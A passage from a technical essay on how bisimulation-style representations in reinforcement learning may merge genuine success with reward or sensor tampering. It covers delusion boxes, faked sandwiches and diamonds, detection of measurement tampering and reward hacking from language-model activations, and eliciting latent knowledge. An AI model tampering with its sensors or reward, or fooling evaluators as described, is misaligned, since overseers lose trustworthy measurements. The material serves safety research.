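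SimSR has a safeguard against collapse, in which an encoder maps states with different values to the same point. Zang and colleagues argue that, at the exact solution, two observations share a latent state only if they have the same value. Success and Tampered have the same observed value, so the safeguard doesn't apply to them. SimSR also cannot match the metric in general, because its distances only run from 0 to 2. With a discount of 0.99, a state that brings reward 1 forever should be 100 away from one that brings 0 forever. SimSR still led the benchmark on numerical inputs, another sign that good returns do not require a faithful metric.

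### Sparse and constant reward

An encoder can also merge too much. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a limit on the on-policy metric,

largest distance ≤ c_R / (1 − c_T) × largest gap in average reward,

where c_R is the weight on reward differences and c_T the weight on differences between next states. In DBC these are 1 and 0.99, so the factor is 100. If the agent's policy never earns a reward, the gap is zero and every distance is zero, whatever the environment is like.

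Suppose the mug robot has not yet delivered a mug. It has received zero reward both when standing beside the sink with the mug and when standing in another room, so an encoder that follows the on-policy metric would merge these two states. Observed reward does distinguish them, since the robot beside the sink is one action away from a reward. The metric over all actions would keep them apart, but the on-policy metric leaves that action out because the current policy never takes it. Merging the states may make the task harder to learn, because the robot can't choose different actions in states it represents identically.

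The collapse is gradual when rewards are rare but not absent. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that when transitions are deterministic and visiting frequencies have settled, the average distance between visited states is the same factor, here 100, times their average reward gap. If half of all steps bring reward 1 and the rest 0, the average gap is 0.5 and the average distance is 50. If only one step in a thousand brings reward 1, the average distance is about 0.2.

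Their analysis also covers constant reward, which successful tampering produces. A robot with a permanently short-circuited sensor collects 1 at every step, whatever happens in the house. If its run never restarts, steps with reward 0 eventually drop out of the replay buffer. The buffer then contains no reward differences for the loss to fit, and the loss's target can fall to zero for every pair of states. An encoder trained this way could stop distinguishing Low from High, as well as Success from Tampered.

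DBC can also fail in the opposite way, with latent vectors that grow without limit. This happens if the dynamics model keeps predicting next states farther apart than the current ones, because each target then exceeds the last. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this on a version of CartPole that rewards the agent only when the pole is within 1% of the usual range of angles. Limiting the length of the vectors prevented it.

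They proposed two further remedies for collapse. One is an intrinsic reward for reaching situations where the agent's dynamics model predicts badly. The other trains the encoder so that a second network can predict the agent's action from two successive latent states. On sparse CartPole with many noise inputs, SAC failed, but the length limit combined with intrinsic reward solved the task. On a task where a car must rock its way up a hill, every method without intrinsic reward stayed near zero. DBC with intrinsic reward was unstable until they added the length limit.

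Intrinsic reward cannot restore a distinction that has completely disappeared. It depends only on the current latent state, the action and the next latent state, so two merged states with merged successors receive the same bonus. It could help earlier in training, while the two latent states still differ, but the bonus fades as the model's predictions improve.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information the agent treats as unrelated to its task could lead to unsafe decisions in new situations. The warning also applies to tampering, which they don't mention.

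### Comparison with exact bisimulation

The denoising factor shows whether an encoder ignores noise, but not whether its other distances are right. Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, checked all the distances in environments small enough to compute the exact metric over all actions. In the main environment, an agent moves and turns on a 3 by 3 grid and gets reward 1 for reaching the center. The agent also observes an irrelevant feature with five possible values, so each real state has five bisimilar versions.

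One study trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action, and compared distances in the hidden layer with the bisimulation metric. The correlation between the two sets of distances never reached 1, which would have meant that they were proportional. Training went through three overlapping phases. The network first grouped states by the rewards a few steps ahead, then the correlation with the metric rose, and finally the correlation fell as the network increasingly grouped states by their action values.

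These networks had no bisimulation loss, so they show what ordinary value learning produces. The last phase corresponds to a coarser abstraction, which groups a tampered state with a genuine one if both have the same action values under the best policy. However, the networks did not fully discard the irrelevant feature. Larger hidden layers gave them enough capacity to learn the right values without grouping equivalent observations.

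Albers and colleagues then added a loss that moved the hidden states toward the exact metric. In a network with ten hidden units, the final correlation was 0.98 with this loss and 0.11 without it. The agent also handled moderately unfamiliar values of the irrelevant feature better. But after they phased the loss out during training, large networks began to distinguish observations by that feature again.

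Like tampering, the irrelevant feature makes bisimilar states look different. If one of its values meant "the sensor is broken", the ordinary networks would often have kept some trace of this. A goal trained on reliable human labels could use that trace, contrary to the merging argument. But the trace can shrink or move as training continues. A goal fitted to the latent states at one point may later fail to separate genuine from tampered states, and none of these losses penalizes that failure.

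### Learned distances

Work in 2026 still trains encoders toward the same target. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes fitting latent distances to the on-policy metric as typical. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the groups its encoder forms are a bisimulation. The encoder therefore cannot merge histories with different observed futures, but it may still separate histories whose observed futures match, because the bisimulation need not be the largest one.

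Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, changed how the network measures the distance between two latent states. A small network looks at both states, z and z′, and produces a matrix G that weights the directions in which they differ:

distance = √((z − z′)ᵀ G (z − z′)).

With a deterministic version of DBC, this raised the average score from 350 to 524 on a running task and from 33 to 181 on a hopping task. The target metric stayed the same, so the target distance between permanent Success and Tampered is still zero.

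However, the new distance makes it easier for a trace of the difference to remain in the vectors. The encoder can give Success and Tampered different vectors if G puts very little weight on the direction that separates them. A small constant in the method keeps this weight above zero, but the minimum can be tiny. If the weight is 0.0001, two vectors that are 1 apart by ordinary distance can have a learned distance of 0.01. A goal computed directly from the vectors could then distinguish the two states, even though the metric loss treats them as nearly identical.

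Roh and colleagues also tested a more flexible alternative, an unrestricted network that outputs a distance for any pair of latent states. When they froze the encoder and trained only this network, the metric loss still fell rapidly, so a low loss doesn't prove that the encoder has merged any states. Their own distance could not reduce the loss nearly as far unless the encoder changed too. Agents trained with the unrestricted network did much worse, which gives engineers a reason to prefer methods that reshape the latent states.

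### From noise to tampering

These studies all test whether encoders remove irrelevant noise, but tampering differs from noise in ways that could matter. In Luo and colleagues' tasks, the noise changes independently of the agent's actions and never affects the reward. Tampering is something the agent does, and it changes the observed reward from 0 to 1. To give the shower and the clean kitchen the same latent state, an encoder has to identify both as high-reward. Its earlier layers may therefore still distinguish the two after the final layer has merged them, and a designer could base the goal on those layers.

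How long a disturbance lasts also matters. Random noise that changes at every step is impossible to predict, so recording it in the latent state makes self-prediction harder. But a permanently broken sensor is perfectly predictable, and recording it adds nothing to the self-prediction loss. Good denoising scores are therefore weak evidence that self-prediction would discard permanent tampering.

No preprint appears to report an experiment that gives tampered states to an encoder trained with a bisimulation loss, but the materials for one exist. Everitt and Hutter built a grid world in which the agent gets more reward by changing how the task's features relate to the reward function's inputs. One could compute the exact metric for a small world like this, as Albers and colleagues did for theirs, and calculate the denoising factor from pairs of genuine and tampered states. A classifier trained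 on the frozen latent states could show whether genuine and tampered states could still be told apart. Repeating the test throughout training, with permanent tampering in some runs and reversible tampering in others, would show how long the difference lasts and whether it lasts longer when tampering is reversible.

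## Representations learned without the task reward

Deep bisimulation for control learns similar representations for Success and Tampered because its training target compares observed rewards, which never differ between the two. If the encoder is trained on something other than observed rewards, Premise 1 of the merging argument no longer describes it. But an encoder that keeps Success and Tampered apart helps only if the agent's goal also depends on the difference.

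No encoder can separate states that look identical, so suppose the robot in the three-state example has a second camera that the reward program does not use. It shows a dirty floor in Start, a clean floor in Success, and a dirty floor with a picture glued over the first camera in Tampered. The rewards and transitions stay as they were. (Tampering that fakes both cameras is a harder case, which the delusion box raises.)

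### Dropping the reward term

In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent to plan from images without reward data. They started from joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that predict the latent state of the next image instead of the image itself. These networks tend to store "slow features" such as the background, because things that hardly change are easy to predict. DINO-WM, the model they set out to improve, plans badly when the background changes.

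For a designer worried about tampering, this flaw is useful, since a picture glued permanently over a camera is also a slow feature.

Their method passes each image through a frozen, pretrained image encoder. A second, trainable encoder compresses the result into a latent state w, and a transition model T predicts the next latent state. For pairs of recorded steps, training minimizes the prediction error plus a multiple of

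(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)².

Toso and colleagues used the on-policy bisimulation loss without the reward gap, which they dropped because reward data would tie the encoder to one task. When they trained a reward predictor on their maze task, its loss fell to almost zero early on, so they concluded that the reward term added little.

Without rewards, however, bisimulation can merge all states. If we put Start, Success and Tampered in a single class, every action leads from each of them into that class with probability 1, so the grouping passes the transition test. Every distance in the metric is also zero, as it is for a policy that never earns a reward, because there are no reward differences. An encoder that gives every image the same latent state therefore makes both parts of the loss zero.

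Toso and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that penalizes the encoder if the latent states in a batch vary too little in some direction or if several directions carry the same information. The metric's own target is zero for every pair, so the distances that remain after training come from this term and from the pretrained features.

The variance term can be satisfied with the smallest penalty by separating states that stay different permanently. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Success and Tampered are D apart. Each leads only to itself, so an accurate model predicts next states that are also D apart, and the penalty is (D − 0.9D)² = 0.01D². Keeping Start at the same distance from Success can add a much larger penalty. A model trained on squared error predicts that "work" leads halfway from Start to Success, so the penalty for comparing that step with a step in Success is (D − 0.45D)², or about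 0.30D². The variance term on its own would therefore favor keeping Success and Tampered apart.

Toso and colleagues had the equivalent problem with backgrounds. With an ordinary variance term, latent states for the same maze position still differed by background after 50 epochs of training. The differences shrank when they exempted the direction in which the latent states vary most from that term, because background dominates that direction in their pretrained features. So whether the encoder merges Success and Tampered depends on whether the second camera's evidence lies along the exempted direction. A dirty floor that fills the image might lie along it, as the background does, while a small picture over a lens might not.

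*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* keeps the space from collapsing to a point in another way, while retaining a reward term. It replaces the actual reward gap with the gap between random draws from a reward predictor whose standard deviation σ cannot fall to zero. Two independent draws with the same mean and σ differ by about 1.13σ on average, so the target distance stays positive even where every reward is 0. But the noise does not favor the differences that matter, since it adds as much distance between two views that differ only in their clouds as between Success and Tampered.

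The main experiment with JEPA-Bisim used PointMaze, in which a ball moves through a maze to a target. Toso and colleagues tested 50 pairs of start and goal positions under five changes to the scenery, one of which added moving dots.

| Task and model | Success rate, original scenery | Average relative loss, changed scenery |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% (a gain) |
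| PushT, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% |
| PushT, JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 7.8% |

In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Both models trained on only 1,000 samples. JEPA-Bisim did worse with the original scenery but better on average with the changed scenery, about 33% against 25%. The changes didn't affect the dynamics or the goal, so these results show only that the encoder ignores things it should ignore.

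The planner in JEPA-Bisim encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result lies close to that encoding. Any difference the encoder keeps therefore affects how close a result is to the goal. When the goal image shows a clean floor, covering the first camera does not reach the goal if the encoder gives Tampered a different latent state. But if the encoder has merged the two states, covering the camera reaches the goal more reliably than cleaning does.

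### Keeping what the agent controls

Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, replaced the reward gap instead of deleting it. Their method, action-bisimulation, first trains an encoder ψ so that a second network can tell from ψ(s) and ψ(s′) which action led from s to s′. A penalty on the size of ψ discourages it from storing anything else. The distance between two states is then

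d(s, t) = (1 − c) × ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c × (average over actions of W(P(s, a), P(t, a))).

The second term carries differences in control backward in time. A wall ten steps away affects which moves will work later but not the next move, so ψ alone may ignore it. The average gives every action equal weight, so the distance does not depend on a policy. The distance also does not collapse, as long as ψ distinguishes at least some states.

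In the three-state example, ψ has to distinguish Success from Tampered. If it merged them, a network could not determine which action made the agent leave Start. With all three actions equally common, the probability of "tamper" would be 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 64%. The second camera's image identifies the action with certainty, so ψ must keep that information. If ψ places the two states δ apart, the formula gives d = (1 − c)δ + cd, because neither state ever changes. So d = δ, even though the states never differ in reward.

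This is a counterexample to the idea that compression must merge the two states, but it works only if different actions lead to them. Suppose that while "working" the robot sometimes cleans the floor and sometimes accidentally covers the first camera with a picture. Both results then come from the same action, so ψ can merge them. Real robots choose small movements of wheels and grippers, and the last movement before success may be the same as the last one before tampering.

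Rudolph and colleagues describe another weakness. If a small display in the image shows the agent's last action, an encoder can predict actions from the display alone and ignore the rest of the scene. In our example, it would merge all three states. Their theorem guarantees that the representation drops features unconnected to the agent's actions, but not that it keeps everything the agent controls. They also note that the method can miss things that matter for reward but lie outside the agent's control, such as the location of a goal.

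The researchers trained encoders on random actions without rewards, then used them to start ordinary reinforcement learning on navigation tasks. Agents with action-bisimulation learned faster than agents with other encoders, especially when video clips played in the background of a maze. Their final scores were less impressive. In Habitat, a simulator built from scans of real buildings, action-bisimulation reached 0.775, an encoder trained only to predict single actions reached 0.772, and an agent without pretraining reached 0.728. The single-action encoder finished slightly ahead on the other two tasks in the comparison.

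A more informative test for tampering confined the agent to a corridor. The latent state changed with obstacles inside the corridor but not with equally visible obstacles outside it. The encoder had learned to ignore objects that could not affect the agent's movements.

An agent that starts from this encoder still learns its behavior from observed reward. In the three-state example, it would represent Success and Tampered separately but still tamper, because tampering is worth 8.90 and working is worth 8.18. Rudolph and colleagues got their best results when they let reward training modify the encoder too, so the encoder could gradually lose a distinction it made at the start. A designer who wanted to define a goal on the latent states would have to freeze the encoder or keep checking that it still separates the two states.

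### Predicting several outcomes

A designer who knows which facts matter can have the representation predict them directly. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, which presents research from 2018 to 2021, describe each step by a list of outcomes σ, such as stepping on a green tile or a red one. A task's reward is a weighted sum of these outcomes,

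r = σ₁w₁ + σ₂w₂ + … + σ_d w_d,

and tasks can share outcomes while weighting them differently. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same expected sequence of outcomes from both. This is the condition for a reward-predictive representation with a list of numbers in place of each reward. The list may include outcomes with a weight of 0, which leave the reward unchanged but can still force the representation to keep states apart.

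Suppose one outcome is the observed reward, with weight 1, and another is "the second camera shows a clean floor", with weight 0. The second outcome is 1 at every step from Success and 0 at every step from Tampered, so the representation separates the two states. If the second outcome were "the floor has just become clean", it would be 0 at every step from both states, and they would merge again. The outcomes in both of the paper's main experiments are changes of this kind, such as gaining a piece of wood or a key.

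In Craftworld, one of those experiments, an agent on a 4 by 4 grid collects wood and stone, makes a handle and a head, and combines them into a hammer. Each action loses the agent 1 point, except the last, which earns 1,000. For each of 100 tasks, Vereecken and colleagues tested reusable skills extracted from solutions to 99 others. The skills' actions depended on predicted outcomes up to k steps ahead. Agents with these skills learned faster than an agent without them for every k from 1 to 4, and k = 3 worked best. In the other experiment, Lightworld, agents pass through locked rooms. With five rooms, only the agent with outcome-based skills earned a positive return on average.

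In both experiments, an oracle supplied perfect outcome predictions, so the results do not show that an agent could learn to make them. The number of predictions also grows quickly with the length of the action sequences. In a set of small grid worlds with four actions, predicting the outcomes of all 5,460 sequences of up to six actions identified 370 distinct states, while using only sequences of up to three actions identified 217.

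The designer can make the goal use the distinction simply by changing the weights. Moving the weight of 1 from observed reward to the clean floor makes working worth 8.18 and tampering worth nothing. However, this replaces the reward signal, and it helps only as long as the agent cannot fake the second camera. If tampering can fake every outcome, the merging argument still holds no matter how many outcomes are added.

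### Measurement tampering in language models

Large language models learn a representation by predicting text before reward training begins. A story in which a company forges its bank statements continues differently from one in which it makes money, so a good text predictor needs to represent the difference. Later training may adjust the representation, but ordinary reward training has no term that penalizes the model for keeping this distinction.

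Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built an early test of whether one can recover such a difference. In one of their four datasets, short Python programs put a diamond in a vault, whose contents a robber and a protector can then change. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. A program can remove the diamond and still pass, for example by leaving a hard rock behind and overwriting the functions that report the other two properties. The other three datasets use stories about an AI with a profit target, edited texts, and functions that pass their test cases but may be wrong.

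The models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters and learned to predict the measurements. The detection methods could use true labels only from a trusted set of easy cases, in which the measurements were always right. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a genuine success above a fake one when every measurement was positive for both, so random guessing would score 50%.

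Several methods froze the model and trained only a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers computed inside the network). One probe learned to recognize cases in which the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that someone tampered with one of them. It beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, the stories and the edited texts, even though the measurements in the test cases never disagreed. Partial and complete tampering therefore had something in common in the activations, even though the models had trained on the measurements.

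Bisimulation gives a plausible reason. A model that must predict each measurement separately needs information about how the tampering works, because some attempts falsify one measurement but not the others. Similarly, when tampering might be discovered, its imperfection keeps the tampered and genuine states distinct. On the function dataset, which lacks such partly failed attempts, no probe beat the simple baselines, although the models also predicted that dataset's measurements poorly.

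These results are now dated. They come from small models and fixed datasets in which the experimenters created the fake examples, and no model had learned to tamper for reward.

### Activations of models that game their tests

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another to game evaluations, using examples that exploit weak scoring rules. They then trained a classifier to tell from the activations which version was generating text.

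They tested the classifier on model versions it had not been trained on, in which 5% to 90% of the training examples were reward hacks. GPT-4o labeled each answer as a hack or not. Measured against these labels, the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when there are no missed hacks or false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. In Llama the signal was strongest early in the model's written reasoning, and in Qwen it grew toward the end.

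The classifier may have scored high by recognizing the style of the hacking version rather than by telling real success from a gamed test. The two versions had trained on different text, so they could also differ in style.

A method that does not learn from hacked answers avoids this problem. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) use the meanings of words, without labeled examples, to find directions in a model's activations. They choose words for a property and for its opposite, trace each word's effect on the output back to an earlier layer, and subtract the average of one group from that of the other. The paper is mainly about uncertainty, but an appendix offers preliminary evidence that the same method can detect reward hacking.

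These results suggest that the merging argument describes current language models poorly, at least when the cheating is visible in the text they process. The results leave open whether prolonged reinforcement learning on a corrupted reward would gradually erase the difference between a model's representations of tampered and genuine states. The models of Wilhelm and colleagues learned to hack by imitating examples, which changes a model much less.

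### From the representation to the goal

A model can represent cheating accurately and still cheat. The hacking models studied by Wilhelm and colleagues produced gamed answers while their activations contained a signal that revealed the gaming.

Defining a goal on a model's activations is harder than using true labels to find the difference between genuine and fake success there. A designer who has labels only for trusted cases cannot tell "the task succeeded" from "every measurement is positive", because both fit those cases perfectly. On the stories dataset, some of the probes that Roger and colleagues trained on trusted cases ranked fake successes above genuine ones significantly more than half the time, so the information was available but the probes used it in the wrong direction. A model trained with the true labels was almost perfect on the same stories.

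Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the model's activations along it and watching the behavior. When Braun and colleagues pushed activations along their uncertainty directions, the models' answers became hesitant and less confident even on simple questions, so those directions affect what the models do. Researchers could run the same test on directions for reward hacking.

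If erasing the distinction between tampered and genuine states changed an agent's behavior, that would not show that the agent's goal depended on the distinction, because an agent can also use it to cheat better. If the glue on the picture sometimes failed, a robot pursuing only observed reward would need to recognize that it was in Tampered to press the picture back into place. Erasing the distinction would change its behavior, although its goal never depended on whether the floor was clean. A better test makes the observed rewards equal. If "tamper" succeeded half the time, like "work", both would be worth 8.18, and an agent pursuing only observed reward would have no reason to prefer either. An agent whose goal used the distinction would choose "work" every time, even if the experimenter made tampering slightly easier.

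## Predicting observations instead of reward: the delusion box

An encoder that has to predict all sensor readings must keep much more information about the world than one that predicts only reward. For the robot, this information included the second camera's view of a dirty floor, which kept Tampered separate from Success. But the robot could not fake that view. If an agent can fake all its sensors at once, the merging problem returns, even though the encoder ignores reward.

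### The sandwich example

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, want the system that puts food in a room to aim for real food, since a fake sandwich could fool the camera, the scale and the human observer. They suggest that someone first place a real sandwich there while the system watches. Whatever state the system then takes the world to be in becomes the goal state G. With an encoder φ that reads the states of the system's world model, the utility of a state S is

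U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖,

which is highest when the encoding of S is the same as that of G. Taylor and colleagues compare three states.

| State | In the room | Camera image now | Image after the system moves the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A real sandwich | Sandwich | Sandwich from a new angle |
| B | A printed picture, a rock on the scale and a fooled person | Sandwich | A sheet of paper |
| C | No sandwich, and a delusion box in place of the sensors | Sandwich | Sandwich from a new angle |

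A and B look the same at first, but moving the camera exposes the paper. Training an encoder to make future observations easy to predict therefore pushes it to separate them, and B ends up far from G. An encoder trained on reward alone might not separate them, so predicting observations is an improvement here. The reward comes from a button the person presses, and if the person stays fooled wherever the camera points, A and B never differ in observed reward.

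Predicting observations does not help with C. In C, the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a virtual world, which returns the observations that each action would have produced from A. Because the future observations are the same in both states, φ may give C the same encoding as A, in which case U gives them the same utility. Taylor and colleagues admit that programming a virtual world seems a strange way to avoid making a sandwich, but they think a system would be more likely to do it if the real task were very difficult.

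*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines "no future observation differs" precisely. Two environments are m-equivalent if, under every policy, each continuation of each history during the first m turns has the same probability in both. If the box's battery lasts 1,000 turns, an environment that starts in A and one that starts in C are 1,000-equivalent. Armstrong treats reward as part of the observation, so states that no observation can distinguish must also have the same observed reward. States with the same observed reward can still differ in other observations, as A and B do.

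Armstrong also defines a stricter relation, in which several agents face the same chance events and pool what they saw. Suppose each of two buttons lights a red or a green lamp at random, and an agent may press only one. One agent can never learn whether the two results are linked, but two agents facing the same chance events could. Even this test would not expose a well-made box. He proves that for any finite number of turns, every environment has a counterpart that passes the stricter test and keeps all its randomness in the initial state. A box with enough memory could make all its random choices at startup and then run as a fixed program.

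### Which agents would use the box

Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action, and at the start the program passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau consider what four kinds of agent would do with the box.

The reinforcement learning agent uses the delusion box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent starts using the box by the time P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5.

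The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations satisfy a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If the box can display the right observations in n steps and the honest route takes l steps, the agent uses the box when P exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. For a box that needs one step, this threshold is 1/8 if the honest route takes four steps and about 1/1,000 if it takes eleven.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct guess about its next observation, so it programs the box to produce observations that are easy to guess. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which wants observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible, does not use the box constantly, because it would learn little from a program it wrote itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* limits this exception to boxes that cannot generate observations at random. Hibbard also notes that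 the arguments about the other three agents are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau call them "arguments".

The reinforcement learning agent has to overwrite only its reward and can still receive its other observations from the real world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they lose their view of the real world. An agent that pursues observed reward therefore has little reason to build state C. Its tampering would look more like the picture over the first camera, and an encoder that predicts all observations would detect the difference. But once the designer replaces reward with U, which depends on features of all the observations, the agent gains nothing by faking only the reward and has a reason to fake all its observations.

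### Slow features

Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at the past as well as the future. Let C⁻ be the state just before the box takes over. In C⁻ the system can still turn back and see that there is no sandwich, so C⁻ and A predict different observations and φ plausibly places them far apart. If φ(C) is close to φ(A), the encoding has to jump between C⁻ and C. They propose restricting φ to prevent such jumps. Features that change slowly had already proved useful in reinforcement learning. Then C would stay close to C⁻ and therefore far from A.

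The argument uses the triangle inequality:

‖φ(C) − φ(A)‖ ≥ ‖φ(C⁻) − φ(A)‖ − ‖φ(C⁻) − φ(C)‖.

If C⁻ is a distance D from A, and no single step can change the encoding by more than δ, then C is at least D − δ from A. How much this bound helps depends on how large D can be compared with δ.

The restriction also applies to honest steps. If an honest route leads from C⁻ to A in n steps, D can be at most nδ, so the guarantee is at most (n − 1)δ. In the three-state example, "work" can lead from Start, the state before tampering, to Success in one step, so n = 1 and the guarantee is zero. A limit strict enough to keep Tampered near Start would also keep Success near Start. If a real sandwich takes 20 steps to make and the box takes one step to switch on, the guarantee can reach 19δ, nearly the whole distance. The remedy works best when the task is long and the shortcut is short, which is also when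 the system gains most from the shortcut.

Tampering can also be gradual. If the system replaces its sensors in m small stages, the encoding may move δ closer to A at each stage, and the guarantee falls to D − mδ. The trace can also fade once the box is running. The simulated room keeps changing, so each moment inside the box is a new state, and its encoding may lie δ closer to that of the matching state in a real room. After D/δ steps the two encodings can coincide. The prediction task does not counteract this drift, because the trace of C⁻ does not help predict any observation.

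The restriction has the opposite of its intended effect if the world model has already merged A and C. A model that learns only to predict observations, and compresses as far as it can, has one state for both. The encoder φ takes that model's states as input, so φ(C) equals φ(A) whatever φ is. The restriction then forces φ(C⁻) to within δ of φ(A), and a system that is about to blind itself gets almost full utility. To avoid this, the designer would have to impose slowness while the world model is learning, or make the model keep a record of the past, such as the fact that the system unplugged the camera.

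The result also depends on which actions the encoder considers. C⁻ differs from A because the system could still turn back, but a system whose policy is to enter the box never does. An encoder that considers only the current policy's actions, like those trained on the on-policy bisimulation metric, might already place C⁻ close to A. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as something to explore and say it still needs formal work and experiments.

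### A distance between two models

The same counterexample came up again in a discussion of *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it has learned about the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the designers want the prediction model to reveal this.

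The standard example in the comments on ARC's post announcing the report is a diamond that should stay in a room. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, mentions a fake diamond and tiny machines that filter what a person sees. Another comment points out that the diamond could be gone even if no sequence of actions would let a human find out.

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. One commenter, the "proposer" in what follows, suggested measuring how far apart the states of the two models are. For a state h of the human's model and a state m of the machine's model, the distance satisfies

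d(h, m) = maxₐ [Δₐ(h, m) + γ × E d(h′, m′)].

Here Δₐ(h, m) is the difference between the two models' predictions of the next observation after action a, and h′ and m′ are the next states, drawn independently. This is close to a bisimulation metric, but with predicted observations instead of rewards and two models instead of one. The proposer first considered a version without a discount but found it too strict, because a single plan could put two states as far apart as possible. A machine that knows more than the human can always find a plan whose outcome it predicts confidently but the human model considers very unlikely.

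Designers could use the distance to score machine states by human values. Each human state gets the weight exp(−βd), where d is its distance from the machine state and β is a positive constant. The machine state's value is the weighted average of the human states' values. If no human state is close, the method raises a warning. Suppose the human model has one state with the diamond, worth 1, and one without it, worth 0. With β = 1, a machine state at distance 0 from the first and 5 from the second gets a value of 0.993.

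A second commenter, the "critic", asked about a machine state in which a box between the AI and its camera and actuators simulates the human's model, starting from h. The predictions for this state and for h agree after every action, so the state's distance from h is zero, and the proposer accepted this. (When outcomes are random, the distance can be positive even between identical states, as with MICo. The tampered state is then as close to h as a perfect copy of h would be.) The tampered state also gets a value of 0.993, and no warning appears because a human state matches it perfectly.

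The critic first saw this counterexample in the sandwich paper and doubted that slow features could handle it. The proposer gave several reasons to think the case was less serious than it looked.

### Knowledge of the tampering

The proposer first argued that nobody can elicit a difference the model does not contain. A model that makes the same predictions from the tampered state and the good one works exactly like a model that represents them as the same state.

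The same result follows from the definition of honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), under which an answer is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, given its beliefs and current information. Inside a perfect box, all the current information is consistent with a real diamond. An agent that considers such boxes rare will therefore answer, honestly but wrongly, that the diamond is there, unless its inputs include a record of having built the box.

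The critic replied that the model must have contained the difference earlier, because it was used to bring about the tampered state, and predicting that this would work required reasoning about how to deceive the sensors. The proposer suggested that some models might wrongly predict that the same actions would lead to the good state. The critic answered that planning with such a model would not produce tampering that works, since deceiving the sensors depends on different details than succeeding at the real task.

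This answer is convincing for a model that works out the consequences of new plans in detail, but it fails for reward-only representations. In the three-state example, the compressed process records that "tamper" leads from Low to High with probability 0.9. An agent that plans with it tampers successfully, even though neither latent state represents a picture or a camera. The agent learned by trial and error that tampering yields reward, and the encoder did not need to preserve the reason.

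For models that contain the reason, it makes sense to ask about a plan before the agent carries it out, and the proposer agreed that asking only about the final state would come too late. But it is also hard to get honest answers about plans. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. An agent that reports what its evaluator would believe scores as well in training as an honest one, and their answers differ only when something later fools the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn, every fully capable agent ends up reporting the evaluator's beliefs. The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the agent, but those methods need the agent's internal state to distinguish tampered states from genuine ones.

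### No motive to tamper

If the tampered state and the good state produce the same observations, they have the same value to an agent whose reward depends on its observations. The proposer concluded that training would put little pressure on the agent to find the narrow path to tampering, at least if it starts in a world where nobody has tampered yet.

The critic answered that the two states may be equally good to be in but not equally easy to reach. Deceiving the sensors is about as hard for an ambitious task as for a modest one, whereas real success gets harder as the task gets more ambitious. The three-state example already contains this difference, with tampering worth 8.90 and working 8.18. If the chance that honest work succeeds on each attempt falls from 50% to 10%, working is worth only 4.74, and at 1% it is worth 0.83, while tampering is still worth 8.90. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking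 agent follows the same pattern, since each extra step on the honest route halves how confident the agent must be in the box before it will use it.

The proposer conceded the point for tasks like these but said the reply was about the diamond task, where the good state already exists and the agent only has to preserve it. The critic expected even preserving it to get harder, because the thieves may become more sophisticated. If the agent gets reward 1 for each step in which the camera shows the diamond, and the discount is 0.9, a diamond that nobody can steal is worth 10. If thieves have a 1% chance of succeeding at each step, and the reward stops for good once they do, guarding the diamond honestly is worth 9.17, while making the camera show it forever is still worth 10.

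Both the reply and its answer apply to reward-only representations, but the answer is stronger there. The agent has to simulate a whole room convincingly to match the good state for an encoder that predicts observations, but it only has to hold one number at its maximum for an encoder that predicts reward. The shower robot did this by getting its sensor wet. Tampering therefore becomes the easier option even for much less difficult tasks.

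### Real threats and guarded boxes

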